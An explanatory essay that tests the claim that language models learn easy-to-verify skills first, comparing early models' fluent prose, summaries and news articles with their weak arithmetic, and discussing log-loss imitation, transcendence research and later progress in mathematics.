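# Hard-to-verify skills that language models learned early by imitating human text

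## The claim that AI masters checkable tasks first, and five skills that seem to break it

Large language models are AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they write by making one prediction after another. A popular explanation for their uneven abilities is that AI masters a task sooner and better when the results are easier to check. Programming and mathematics, where a computer can often test an answer, fit this explanation well, but the early history of the models does not. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could write short news articles that readers could barely tell apart from human ones, yet it got fewer than a third of two-digit multiplications right. Anyone with a pocket calculator can check a multiplication, while no program of the time could reliably tell a good news article from a poor one.

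Multiplication stayed difficult for years. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit products right and GPT-4 got 59%. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) reported 97.8% exact answers from GPT-5 on much harder products, with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. GPT-5 used some 8,700 tokens of working per problem (a token is a word or piece of a word). With the working cut to a minimum, it got 14.2% right. Small models still fail when they have to answer at once. In *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026), Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% of three-digit products right.

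### The verifiability thesis

The best-known statement of the explanation comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a blog post of July 2025. How easily people can train AI to do something, he wrote, "is proportional to how verifiable the task is". He called this verifier's law and attached a forecast to it: AI will solve every task that is solvable at all and easy to verify. A task is verifiable, in his sense, to the extent that it has five properties:

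- Objective truth: people all agree on which solutions are good.
- Fast to verify: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
- Scalable to verify: a grader can check many solutions at the same time. (A grader is anything that scores an output, whether a program, a formula, a person or another model.)
- Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: a grader can rank many solutions to one problem from worse to better, beyond a bare pass or fail.

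Wei reasons from how neural networks learn. Training changes a network in many small steps, and each step needs a score. A task with all five properties supplies many informative scores. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, measures them and builds on the best. One problem he mentions is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. A program can immediately measure any proposed packing, and a smaller outer hexagon is clearly better.

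One half of the law could be true and the other false. The forecast covers only tasks that are easy to verify, so a model that wrote decent news articles in 2020 is no evidence against it. Multiplication is easy to verify, and GPT-5 did eventually learn it. The news articles cast doubt on the proportionality, which implies that AI should learn hard-to-check tasks slowly. Read as a claim about the order and quality of learning, the proportionality is the verifiability thesis: the easier a task's results are to check, the sooner and better AI learns the task.

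As evidence, Wei points to benchmarks, the field's standard tests of progress. Most are easy to verify, and AI has so far solved them. This evidence is incomplete, though, because a benchmark that lacks the first four properties would struggle to become popular, as Wei notes. A skill that nobody could score would therefore have few solved benchmarks, however early models learned it.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, drew on the history of computing to reach a similar view in his short essay *Verifiability* (November 2025). He argued that around 1980, the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether someone could write down exact rules for it. For neural networks, he thinks the best predictor is whether the system can practise the work. That requires an environment where it can start over, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic reward for each.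 Skills without such an environment have to come from generalization, where training on some tasks happens to improve others, or from "weaker means like imitation". He expects creative and strategic work to lag, along with tasks that require context and common sense.

That concession can account for the news articles, since newspapers provide many examples to imitate. But "weaker" may be the wrong word for a method that produced passable journalism years before any method produced reliable multiplication. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei similarly limits the role of imitation, arguing that a model needs it to start succeeding at all but must learn from its own attempts to beat its teachers. Wei, who proposed verifier's law, also concedes in a post on benchmarks that language models got good at summarization and translation "faster than we could develop good evals for them"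 (evals are tests), so people stopped measuring those tasks.

By April 2026 Karpathy had loosened the thesis. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), he said that "almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent", and suggested using a council of language models to judge writing. He also thought it mattered what AI companies choose to train on. GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5, which he attributed to a large amount of chess data that OpenAI had added to the training text. The result of a chess game is about as easy to check as any, but on his account the improvement came from more examples of the game, not from a grader.

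The looser version is also harder to refute, because if a task counts as verifiable whenever someone could build a grader for it, hardly any skill a model learns can be a counterexample. A fair test has to define verifiability by the graders that existed when the skill appeared.

### What a model learns from at each stage

The stage of training that produced a skill determines whether it came from imitation or from grading. Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, roughly dates pretraining to 2020, supervised fine-tuning and preference training to 2022, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to 2025.

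Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model processes an enormous amount of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token the human writer used. *Intuitions on Language Models* (Wei, 2024) describes this as learning a huge number of tasks at once. For example, a model needs some grammar to continue "In my free time, I like to" with *code* rather than *banana*, and some ability to translate to give *bonita* rather than *hola* as the Spanish for "pretty". It needs some arithmetic to complete "3 + 8 + 4 =" in an answer key with 15 rather than 11. Because pretraining rewards arithmetic too, it is even odder that models learned multiplication late.

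Pretraining produces a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, says that a base model knows a great deal but "can do almost nothing with it on command". GPT-3 was a base model in 2020, and the news articles it wrote suggest that this claim is too strong.

Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a much smaller set of chosen demonstrations of the task done well. *Controllable AI* (2026) argues that this stage mostly draws out and formats abilities the model already has. Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and fine-tuning. *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025) explains that mid-training applies the pretraining method to more specialized text, and *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a recent family of open models, describes four rounds of it. In all these stages, the training signal still comes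 from text that the model learns to match.

In preference training, also known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training signal comes from people choosing which of two model outputs they prefer. Developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the main model so that its outputs score higher. *Controllable AI* writes the goal as maximizing E[R(x)], the average reward R over the model's own outputs x. The outputs are now graded, but the grades reflect people's taste.

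Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps this goal but replaces the reward model with a verification function. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name. In a mathematics problem, for instance, a program can compare the model's final answer with the known one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes RLVR as a method for tasks that require factual correctness, such as mathematics and coding. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that its developer preferred RLVR to RLHF because a program could unambiguously check the answer to every training prompt, so there was no need for a reward model whose noise might overwhelm the signal.

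Wei and Karpathy had this last stage, reinforcement learning, in mind when they wrote. *What Broke & Why* calls it "a sculptor, not a source" because it cannot strengthen an attempt that the model never makes. If that is right, even the most checkable skills have to begin with something the model picked up from text.

### Five skills without an answer key

The case against the thesis rests on five skills. *Fluent prose* is text that reads as though a competent person wrote it for the occasion. *Translation* carries the meaning of a text into another language, in words a native speaker would use. *Summarization* shortens a text, keeps what matters and adds nothing false. *Imitation of style* means writing a new text that a reader would take for a given author's work or a piece in a given genre. *Plausible advice*, about health or money for example, has to seem reasonable to a sensible reader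 but doesn't have to work.

All five skills allow many good answers, so an output can differ greatly from a professional's translation or summary and still be just as good. Two of the five resemble Wei's own examples of tasks that are harder to check than to do. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment to propose but would take years to test for health benefits.

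The table shows how the skills, with multiplication for contrast, rate on Wei's five properties. The ratings are based on the graders available in about 2020, which were human readers and fairly simple software. Wei did not rate these skills himself, and several of the "partly" entries are debatable.

| Task | Objective truth | Fast | Scalable | Low noise | Continuous reward | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
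| Multiplication | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | There is one right answer, a program finds it instantly, and counting correct digits gives a graded score. |
| Translation | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Bilingual readers agree on blunders but not on the best wording; software can compare an output only with existing human versions. |
| Summarization | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | The checker has to read the whole source first, and readers differ on what matters in it. |
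| Fluent prose | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Broken grammar shows in seconds; readers dispute quality, and facts take long to check. |
| Imitation of style | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | Only readers who know the original can judge, and nothing settles what its author would have written. |
| Plausible advice | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | A reader can judge plausibility in a minute; the results may take years to show, and luck blurs them. |

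If checkability alone set the order of learning, multiplication would have come first, translation some way behind it, and style and advice last.

"Easy to check" can mean that judging an output is easier than producing a good one, or that checking is quick and inexpensive. The degree to which judging is easier is called the generation–verification gap, and it is small for arithmetic. Wei observes that verifying the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them, and the same is true of long multiplication by hand. Arithmetic scores well in the table because computers can check it at almost no cost. Prose is nearly the reverse, since many readers can recognize a good paragraph that they could not have written, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other.

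### Order, quality and cause

The news articles and the failed multiplications raise three separate questions, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

One question is which skills came first. Dates and test scores can answer it if we judge the skills by a common standard. A news article can still pass as a news article with one detail wrong, but a single wrong digit makes the answer to a multiplication problem wrong. Bolton and colleagues found that when Qwen3.5-2B got a multiplication wrong, its answer was off by 1.1% on average. A casual reader would accept most of those answers. Some of the puzzle may come from marking arithmetic more strictly than prose.

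Learning a skill early doesn't guarantee that models become good at it, because progress can stall. Under Karpathy's version of the thesis, models may surpass the best experts at verifiable tasks while lagging at others. Models learned mathematics late but have since advanced far in it. In their paper on failed multiplication, Bolton and colleagues note that language models have lately resolved open research problems, and they cite a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem. Finding out whether models have come as far in prose or advice requires blind comparisons with skilled people.

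The causes of these strengths and weaknesses are also unclear. A chatbot released in 2023 had typically gone through pretraining, fine-tuning and preference training, and any of the three might explain the quality of its summaries. A shortage of examples doesn't neatly explain the trouble with arithmetic, either. Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems with their answers. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy collapsed on larger ones, so the examples had not taught it a general method for multiplying.

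A defender of the thesis can also reply that pretraining was itself a form of checking, since it compared predicted tokens with the real ones automatically, very quickly, and trillions of times. But each comparison measures agreement with what one person wrote, and whether a model can learn to write well from that alone depends on what the penalty for wrong predictions encourages.

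## What next-word prediction rewards

Pretraining scores each of a model's predictions with a single number, the log loss. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next:

loss = −ln p(next token)

Suppose a model has to predict the last word of "The doctor wrote a prescription". If it gives "prescription" a probability of 0.02, the loss is 3.91. If more training raises the probability to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.51. A probability of 1 would give a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

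Training reduces the average loss over the whole collection of text. That average is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often writers use each word. If 70% of writers finish a certain sentence one way and 30% another, a model that gives the two endings probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. Raising the probability of the popular ending to 0.9 increases the average loss to 0.76, because the loss on the rarer ending rises from 1.20 to 2.30. An ideal model therefore reproduces people's habits, including their mistakes, in exact proportion to how often they occur.

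### Demonstrations in ordinary text

This penalty includes no term for translation or summarization, yet models learn such tasks anyway. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 paper by Radford, Wu and colleagues that introduced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, gives the classic explanation. At the time, researchers usually trained a system to imitate examples of one task. A translation system, for instance, learned the probability of a French sentence given an English one. But language can also state the task, so an instruction to translate, the English sentence and the French sentence can form one stretch of text.

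People write translations and summaries online without being asked. In GPT-2's training text, Radford and colleagues found a quotation from someone who hates the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum", and a news report that quotes a politician's deleted French post and then gives it in English. To predict the words after "which translates as" in that report, a model has to do some translating. Reddit users often add a short version of a long post, labelled "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) drew on a dataset of about 3 million posts with summaries of this kind.

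Radford and colleagues also gave a more formal argument. Supervised training on translation adds up the log loss on the French words of each example. Pretraining adds up the log loss on every word, including those French words, without anyone having to mark them as the answer. A model with the right probabilities everywhere minimizes every part of the sum, so the best solution to the general problem is also the best solution to the translation problem.

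The argument is about a perfect model, though, and Radford and colleagues called the setting "slightly toy". In their preliminary experiments, large enough models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision. Even the largest GPT-2 had not learned all it could from its training text, so it matters which parts of the loss real models reduce first.

### An automatic grader of resemblance

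The defence that pretraining was itself a form of checking is largely right, because log loss is an automatic grader that does well on Wei's five properties. The text records which token came next, so the correct answer is not in dispute, and the score is fast to compute at any scale. The score is also continuous, so a model improves its score by raising the probability of the correct token from 0.02 to 0.05, long before its best guess is right. Wei notes that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing an answer key in advance, and the people who wrote the training text had already done that without meaning to.

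Log loss has hardly any noise as a measure of how well a model predicts human text, but it is a noisy measure of how well the model writes, because words other than the ones the human chose might have worked just as well. When Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 on predicting the last word of a passage, they found that most of its wrong predictions were valid ways to continue the sentence.

The loss is a poor measure of how serious an error is. Suppose a model predicting a word in a flood report gives a probability of 0.4 to the actual word and 0.5 to another. The loss is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. If the actual word is "big" and the other is "large", no reader would mind the error. If the report has "twelve" dead and the other word is "ninety", the error is serious, but the loss is still 0.92. Training also pushes the other word down equally in both cases, in proportion to its probability of 0.5.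 Stiennon and colleagues criticize imitation in general because it does not separate important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between synonyms. Imitation also rewards a model for matching poor demonstrations as well as good ones.

Over many texts, training does treat the two errors differently. Some writers use "large", so the model should keep some probability on it. If the report gave the death toll in its first paragraph, later mentions will nearly always repeat it, and a model that expects "ninety" will keep incurring loss until it learns to use the earlier figure. But if nothing earlier in the text settles the number, the best prediction spreads probability over plausible numbers. A model that then writes the report itself will pick one of them, so it can predict well and still invent facts.

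The loss also puts far more weight on fluency than on any single fact. Raising the probability of every word in a 200-word report from 0.4 to 0.5 cuts the total loss by about 45. Raising the probability of the correct death toll from 0.05 to 0.9 cuts it by 2.9. This suggests that models should first learn the skills that improve many predictions, largely regardless of how easily a person could check the result. Grammar, tone and topic affect nearly every word, while the digits of a multiplication answer matter in very few places. But frequency can't fully explain what models learn, because GPT-3 generalized little from the many multiplication problems that Dziri and colleagues gave it.

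Log loss also differs from the graders Wei had in mind because it never scores anything the model writes. In pretraining, the model predicts each word from the preceding words of a real text, but when it writes, it predicts from its own earlier choices, and a mistake can lead to a context unlike any in its training text. Stiennon and colleagues list this shift among the reasons imitation can fall short of good writing.

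People did some grading before GPT-2's training began. Radford and colleagues collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links with at least 3 "karma", Reddit's score for user votes. They treated this as a sign that readers had found the page interesting, educational or just funny. After clean-up, they had slightly over 8 million documents. The votes were a very coarse human judgment of quality, since they gave the model no information about which sentences on a page were good.

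### How imitation can beat its demonstrators

A model that has learned exactly how often people make each mistake can still make fewer mistakes than they do, because it doesn't have to write in the proportions it has learned. Suppose 70% of texts answer a question correctly, and the other 30% split evenly between three wrong answers. A model that has learned these proportions will be right 70% of the time if it picks answers at random according to their probabilities, which is called sampling, and every time if it always picks the most probable answer.

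Users and developers control this with a setting called temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are, and lower temperatures favour the more likely options. At 0.5, the usual formula squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which raises the correct answer from 70% to 94%. Near zero, the model almost always gives its most likely answer. Lowering the temperature would also work if only 20% of texts were right, provided that no single wrong answer was as common.

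Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a model can outperform everyone it learned from. They proved that it never can with plain sampling if each writer is equally likely to have answered each question, because its average score is then the average of the writers' scores, which can't exceed the best one. Sampling at low temperature can do better because it works like a majority vote among the writers. When their mistakes differ, the wrong votes are split among several answers, and the right answer gets the most votes.

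Researchers tested the idea on chess. They trained three models to predict the next character in records of human games from the website Lichess. Each model had 50 million parameters, which is small by current standards. The training data included only the moves and the result of each game, without the rules, pictures of the board or player ratings. The three models learned from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively, and each played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature close to zero, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of around 1500.

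Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the voting explanation, because weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and if different players blunder in different places, the vote removes those moves.

The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players. Zhang and colleagues suspect that stronger players choose moves too similar for a vote to help much, and the moves in that dataset did vary less in common positions. They also warn that their result concerns removing errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

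Votes can converge on a good chess move or the right answer to a factual question, but often not on a piece of prose. A hundred good essays on one subject may share hardly a sentence, so a vote among them may have no winner. Stiennon and colleagues note that searching for more probable text can produce repetition. Their summaries, however, were better at temperature zero than at higher settings, perhaps because the source text narrows the choice. Voting may therefore help least with the skills that are hardest to check.

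### When the writers specialize, and when they share mistakes

A model can also outperform the people it imitates because people write about different subjects. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a lawyer and a cryptographer. Suppose each is right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% of the time in the other's. On an even mix of questions, each gets 50%. If each also writes 90% of the texts in their own field, a model that imitates both will be right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), even with plain sampling. It does better than either person because most of its training text on each subject came from the one who knew that subject better.

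For two writers a and b, Abreu and colleagues state the necessary condition as

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

Here r is how well a writer does on a given question, g is the probability that a text on that question comes from that writer, and E is the average over questions. In other words, whoever writes more about a question must tend to know more about it.

Researchers tested these ideas on a made-up world of fictional people, places and facts. They trained GPT-2 on paragraphs about this world written by simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs. When each expert was right about only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, a model trained on 100 experts completed over 80% of the facts correctly at temperature 0, but close to 20% at temperature 1. In another experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mostly about those, and the model's accuracy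 was almost perfect when there were enough experts.

Combining knowledge was harder. One expert might know who wrote a book, and another might know where that author was born. Nobody in the training data knows both facts, but a model trained on both experts' writing could combine them to work out where the book's author was born. On questions like this, a larger model, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, got 34% right, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which answers were common. It got more than 60% right when it wrote down the intermediate step. So imitation can produce answers that no demonstrator had, although in this test it did so unreliably.

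All of this depends on writers making different mistakes from one another, or on knowledgeable people writing most of the text. Suppose 60% of texts repeat the same medical myth and 40% give the correct answer. A model that matches these frequencies is right 40% of the time when it samples, and always wrong when it picks the most probable answer. Lowering the temperature therefore makes a popular error more frequent. Advice about health and money seems especially prone to this problem, since people with no expertise often write about both.

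A vote also can't supply a skill that is missing from the text. Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills. If models can acquire such skills from prediction, something other than a vote must explain how.

### Yudkowsky's argument that prediction is harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it did. He is responding to the common assumption that a model trained on human text can at best become as intelligent as the humans who wrote it.

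One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Anyone can write such a line by choosing two primes and multiplying them. The model sees the product first and has to predict the factors, which is extremely hard for large numbers. If it can't factor the number, it can do little better than give each digit a probability of 0.1, for a log loss of 2.30 per digit. A model that could factor would have almost no loss, so training would reward an ability that the writer didn't have.

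More ordinary texts raise the same problem, because writers often report things they could not have predicted, such as the results of an experiment or the day's news. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives a medical example, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Soares. Doctors who don't understand a new disease can still record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. To predict the fever from the cough, a model would need something like a theory of the disease.

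Yudkowsky also points out that people may spend hours or days on a text, while the model has only a small, fixed amount of computation for each token. This could help explain why multiplication came late. When a text gives a product without the working, the model has to produce in one go what a person worked out in many steps. In the tests by Kreitner and colleagues, even GPT-5 did far worse when its working was cut to a minimum.

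From such cases, Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". Several replies under the post accept that human ability is not an upper limit but doubt that we can learn much about real models from this. Paul Christiano, who led the OpenAI team behind the summarization paper by Stiennon and colleagues, compares next-word prediction to a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see an encrypted version of your opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption. But a player who wins a third of the time is just guessing, and we can't infer that player's skill from the difficulty of perfect play. Language models are also far from perfect prediction.

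Christiano also asks whether a model does its useful thinking in order to predict what people write, or by predicting the reasoning steps a person would write down. He suggests comparing a model's direct forecast of a news story with what it says when it imitates a person thinking the question through. The more the imitated reasoning outperforms the direct forecast, the more the model depends on thinking that people have already demonstrated. He expected this to remain an open empirical question until well after AI had transformed society.

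Jan Kulveit, another respondent, argues that models have limited capacity and must use it where it reduces the loss most, which would rarely mean predicting someone's random slips or factoring huge numbers. He thinks the simplest way to predict systematic errors is often to copy the process that caused them, which brings prediction back close to imitation. He also rejects the contrast with humans, because brains too learn by predicting sensory input, and that task has no upper limit either. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar comparison.

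A commenter called titotal argued that a model trained only on human chess games would become very good at predicting human moves but would lose badly to Stockfish, because Stockfish is designed to play well. Tom Shlomi replied that a game record can state the winner before the moves, so a good enough predictor could play superhuman chess if the user began the text by stating that the predictor's side wins.

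The chess experiments by Zhang and colleagues, published a year later, partly support both sides. Their models, trained to predict human moves, beat the players they learned from by up to about 500 rating points. But the model trained on players rated up to 1000 would still probably lose to Stockfish, a program built to win, on its lowest setting, and the model trained on the strongest players did no better than those players.

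One defender of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, in a later review, reduces its argument to the claim that log loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. That claim seems right, and it is enough to refute the idea of a strict ceiling at that level. How far real training gets depends on how often an ability helps predict text and how hard the ability is to learn. Another reviewer considered the question academic by 2024, because developers were also using synthetic data, human feedback and other kinds of training. GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 came before those additions, so they had learned whatever they could do from predicting text.

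## What language models could do in 2019 and 2020

GPT-2 could barely summarize. Radford and colleagues gave it news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail, added "TL;DR:" after each one, and kept the first three sentences it wrote. They scored these with ROUGE, a rough guide to quality that measures how many words and phrases an output shares with a reference summary. GPT-2 averaged 21.40, while three random sentences from the article averaged 20.98 and the article's first three sentences averaged 31.55. The best system at the time, which was trained for the task, scored 32.75.

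Without the "TL;DR:" hint, GPT-2's score dropped to 15.03, so the model had learned what usually follows that label. Its outputs looked like summaries, but they often focused on the latter part of the article and mixed up details, such as how many cars had crashed or whether a logo was on a hat or a shirt. Log loss barely penalizes these errors. Radford and colleagues called the summaries "rudimentary" by quantitative measures, and thought GPT-2's performance without task-specific training was "far from use-able" in practice.

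GPT-2 was no better at some tasks that have an answer key. It answered 4.1% of a standard set of factual questions correctly. Alec Radford, who had considered himself good at trivia, answered 14 out of 100 correctly under the same conditions. The 2019 results therefore don't show that GPT-2 was clearly better at either easy-to-verify or hard-to-verify skills.

### GPT-3's news articles

GPT-3 allows a better comparison because the same model was given tests of both kinds. It had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it without further training for any particular task. They mainly used few-shot prompting, which means putting some worked examples in the model's input.

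The news test used the titles and subtitles of 25 newser.com articles that were not in the training data. GPT-3's input contained three other news articles as examples, followed by one of these titles and subtitles, and the model wrote an article of about 200 words. To keep people from choosing the best outputs, a program picked whichever of five attempts was closest in length to the human-written article.

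About 80 people in the United States then took a quiz of 25 articles, roughly half by people and half by GPT-3. They rated each one on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle. Excluding "I don't know" answers, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another group read articles from a deliberately bad model, which was small, had no example articles to follow and chose its words more randomly. That group was right 86% of the time, so participants could notice bad writing. Accuracy was 76% for the smallest version of GPT-3 and 55% for the second largest.

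Earlier research had found that people get better at spotting machine-written text when the passages are longer. Brown and colleagues therefore ran a preliminary test with 12 world news stories from Reuters and versions of about 500 words written by GPT-3. They showed each article in three stages, 30 seconds apart, and added comprehension questions so that people would read closely. Participants were again right 52% of the time, compared with 88% for articles from the bad model.

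The article that fooled the most people was about a split in the United Methodist Church over gay marriage. Only 12% of judgments on it were correct. It reads like a news digest and repeatedly cites the Washington Post, but it also says that some members left in 1968 to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church, which actually merged with the Methodists that year. Participants could have found this error by looking it up, but they were told not to. The easiest article to spot, with 61% of judgments correct, was about the actor Joaquin Phoenix's tuxedo. In it, a television host tells him three times in a row that he can change his mind.

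Brown and colleagues also published four poems that GPT-3 wrote in the style of Wallace Stevens, without editing them or choosing the best. One includes the line "And I must think in lines of grey". They reported no score for the poems, and it's hard to see what score they could have used.

### GPT-3's arithmetic

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on arithmetic, with 2,000 random problems of each type and worked examples in the input. They counted only answers that were exactly right. They also tested whether GPT-3 could recover common words spelled backwards, such as "objects" from "stcejbo".

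| Task | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | 25–26% |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | 9–10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 29.2% |
| Two operations on one-digit numbers, such as 9 × (7 + 5) | 21.3% |
| Reading a word spelled backwards | 0.44% |

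GPT-3 doesn't seem to have memorized its answers to arithmetic problems. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their three-digit problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Some of GPT-3's mistakes, such as failing to carry a 1, also suggest that it was attempting the calculation.

A program can instantly check any answer in the table, so ease of checking can't explain why the scores range from 100% to almost zero. The number of steps a problem takes explains more of the spread, since accuracy fell steeply as the numbers got longer.

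### Is the comparison fair?

We can't compare the 52% and the 29.2% directly. Passing for human is a less demanding test than getting an exact answer, as the error in the Methodist article shows. Exact marking can also make a half-learned skill look almost absent. If a model gets each digit of a four-digit product right 74% of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole product right only 30% of the time.

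Scores on different tasks are easier to compare when people have done the same tasks. GPT-3 also answered 374 analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, such as choosing the pair of words related in the same way as "audacious" and "boldness". These questions have an answer key, as arithmetic does. GPT-3 got 65.2% right, while the average college applicant got 57% and random guessing would give 20%. GPT-3 could therefore do well under strict marking when the task was about words, but it did far worse than people on mathematics. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from school competitions and marked only the final answers. GPT-3 solved 5.2% of the test problems. A computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics solved 8 out of a sample of 20, working by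 hand for an hour.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that models' worked solutions to MATH problems were coherent and on topic even when the answers were wrong. The models had learned to write text that read like a solution before they could solve the problems. At that time, models that wrote out a solution first got fewer answers right than models that answered immediately.

The lower bar matters more for some skills than for others. The news test measures fluent prose reasonably well, but a summary also has to be accurate, and GPT-2's summaries often were not.

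The judges of the news articles were ordinary internet users. Brown and colleagues chose them to find out how well an average person could detect the model's writing, and they mention evidence that detection software may do better than people. An editor, or a reader free to look up a few facts, might well have done better too. The test also measured whether people could tell a model's article from a human's, and a dull article can pass as human work. The results support the claim that GPT-3 wrote convincing short news stories for casual readers, but not that it wrote as well as a good reporter.

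Some of GPT-3's failures may have come mainly from how it received the text. Its tokens average about 0.7 words each, so it doesn't receive most words as a series of letters. That probably explains much of its trouble with words spelled backwards. It scored 66.9% on a task where stray punctuation separated the letters of a word, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". But tokens are a poor explanation for its multiplication results. GPT-3 scored 100% on two-digit addition and 29.2% on two-digit multiplication, although both tasks use the same numbers in the same form.

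The difference in the number of available examples matters more. The web is full of prose, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that mathematics is a small fraction of online text. They gave GPT-2 extra training on 23 gigabytes of mathematics exercises and solutions, and its largest version then scored 6.9% on MATH, slightly more than the far larger GPT-3. The extra examples helped, but the score was still very low. News articles were less common in GPT-3's training text than in GPT-2's. Without example articles in its input, GPT-3 often treated the opening sentence of a news story as a tweet and wrote replies to it. However, its training text still contained an enormous amount of prose.

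However, this objection doesn't defend the verifiability thesis, because it attributes models learning some skills first to the number of examples rather than ease of checking. For pretraining, that explanation is probably closer to the truth.

The 2020 results contradict the general rule that models learn easy-to-check skills first, but they don't support the opposite rule. GPT-2 was poor at summarizing, which is hard to check, and GPT-3 beat the average college applicant on analogy questions, which can be marked with an answer key. How easy a skill was to check seems to have had little to do with whether these models learned it from text.

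Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2020 neural network trained for one task, symbolic integration, which is a standard exercise in calculus. It solved over 95% of problems after learning from examples that a program had generated. When software can produce both the problems and the correct answers, developers don't have to rely on what people have written.

### How mathematics caught up

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that bigger models were solving most other text-based tasks but improving only slowly at mathematics. If the trend on the MATH benchmark continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40%. They concluded that the field would probably need new algorithms.

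In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems on that year's AIME, an exam for the best high school mathematicians in the United States. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 12%.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, requires full proofs. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together earned 28 of the 42 points, enough for a silver medal, according to *Google DeepMind’s Gemini achieves gold medal at Math Olympiad* (2025). In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard with the same score, solving the same five of the six problems (Willison, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*,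 2025).

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. That is probably more Lean code than people had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, after several independent checking programs had accepted it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

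| Date | Result | Who or what checked it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | GPT-3 solves 5.2% of MATH problems | A program that compares final answers | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| September 2024 | o1 solves 94.8% of MATH problems | The answer key | OpenAI |
| July 2025 | Two AI systems each earn 35 of 42 olympiad points | Human markers | Willison |
| November 2026 | Alpöge and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis | Several proof-checking programs | Lean and Mathlib communities |

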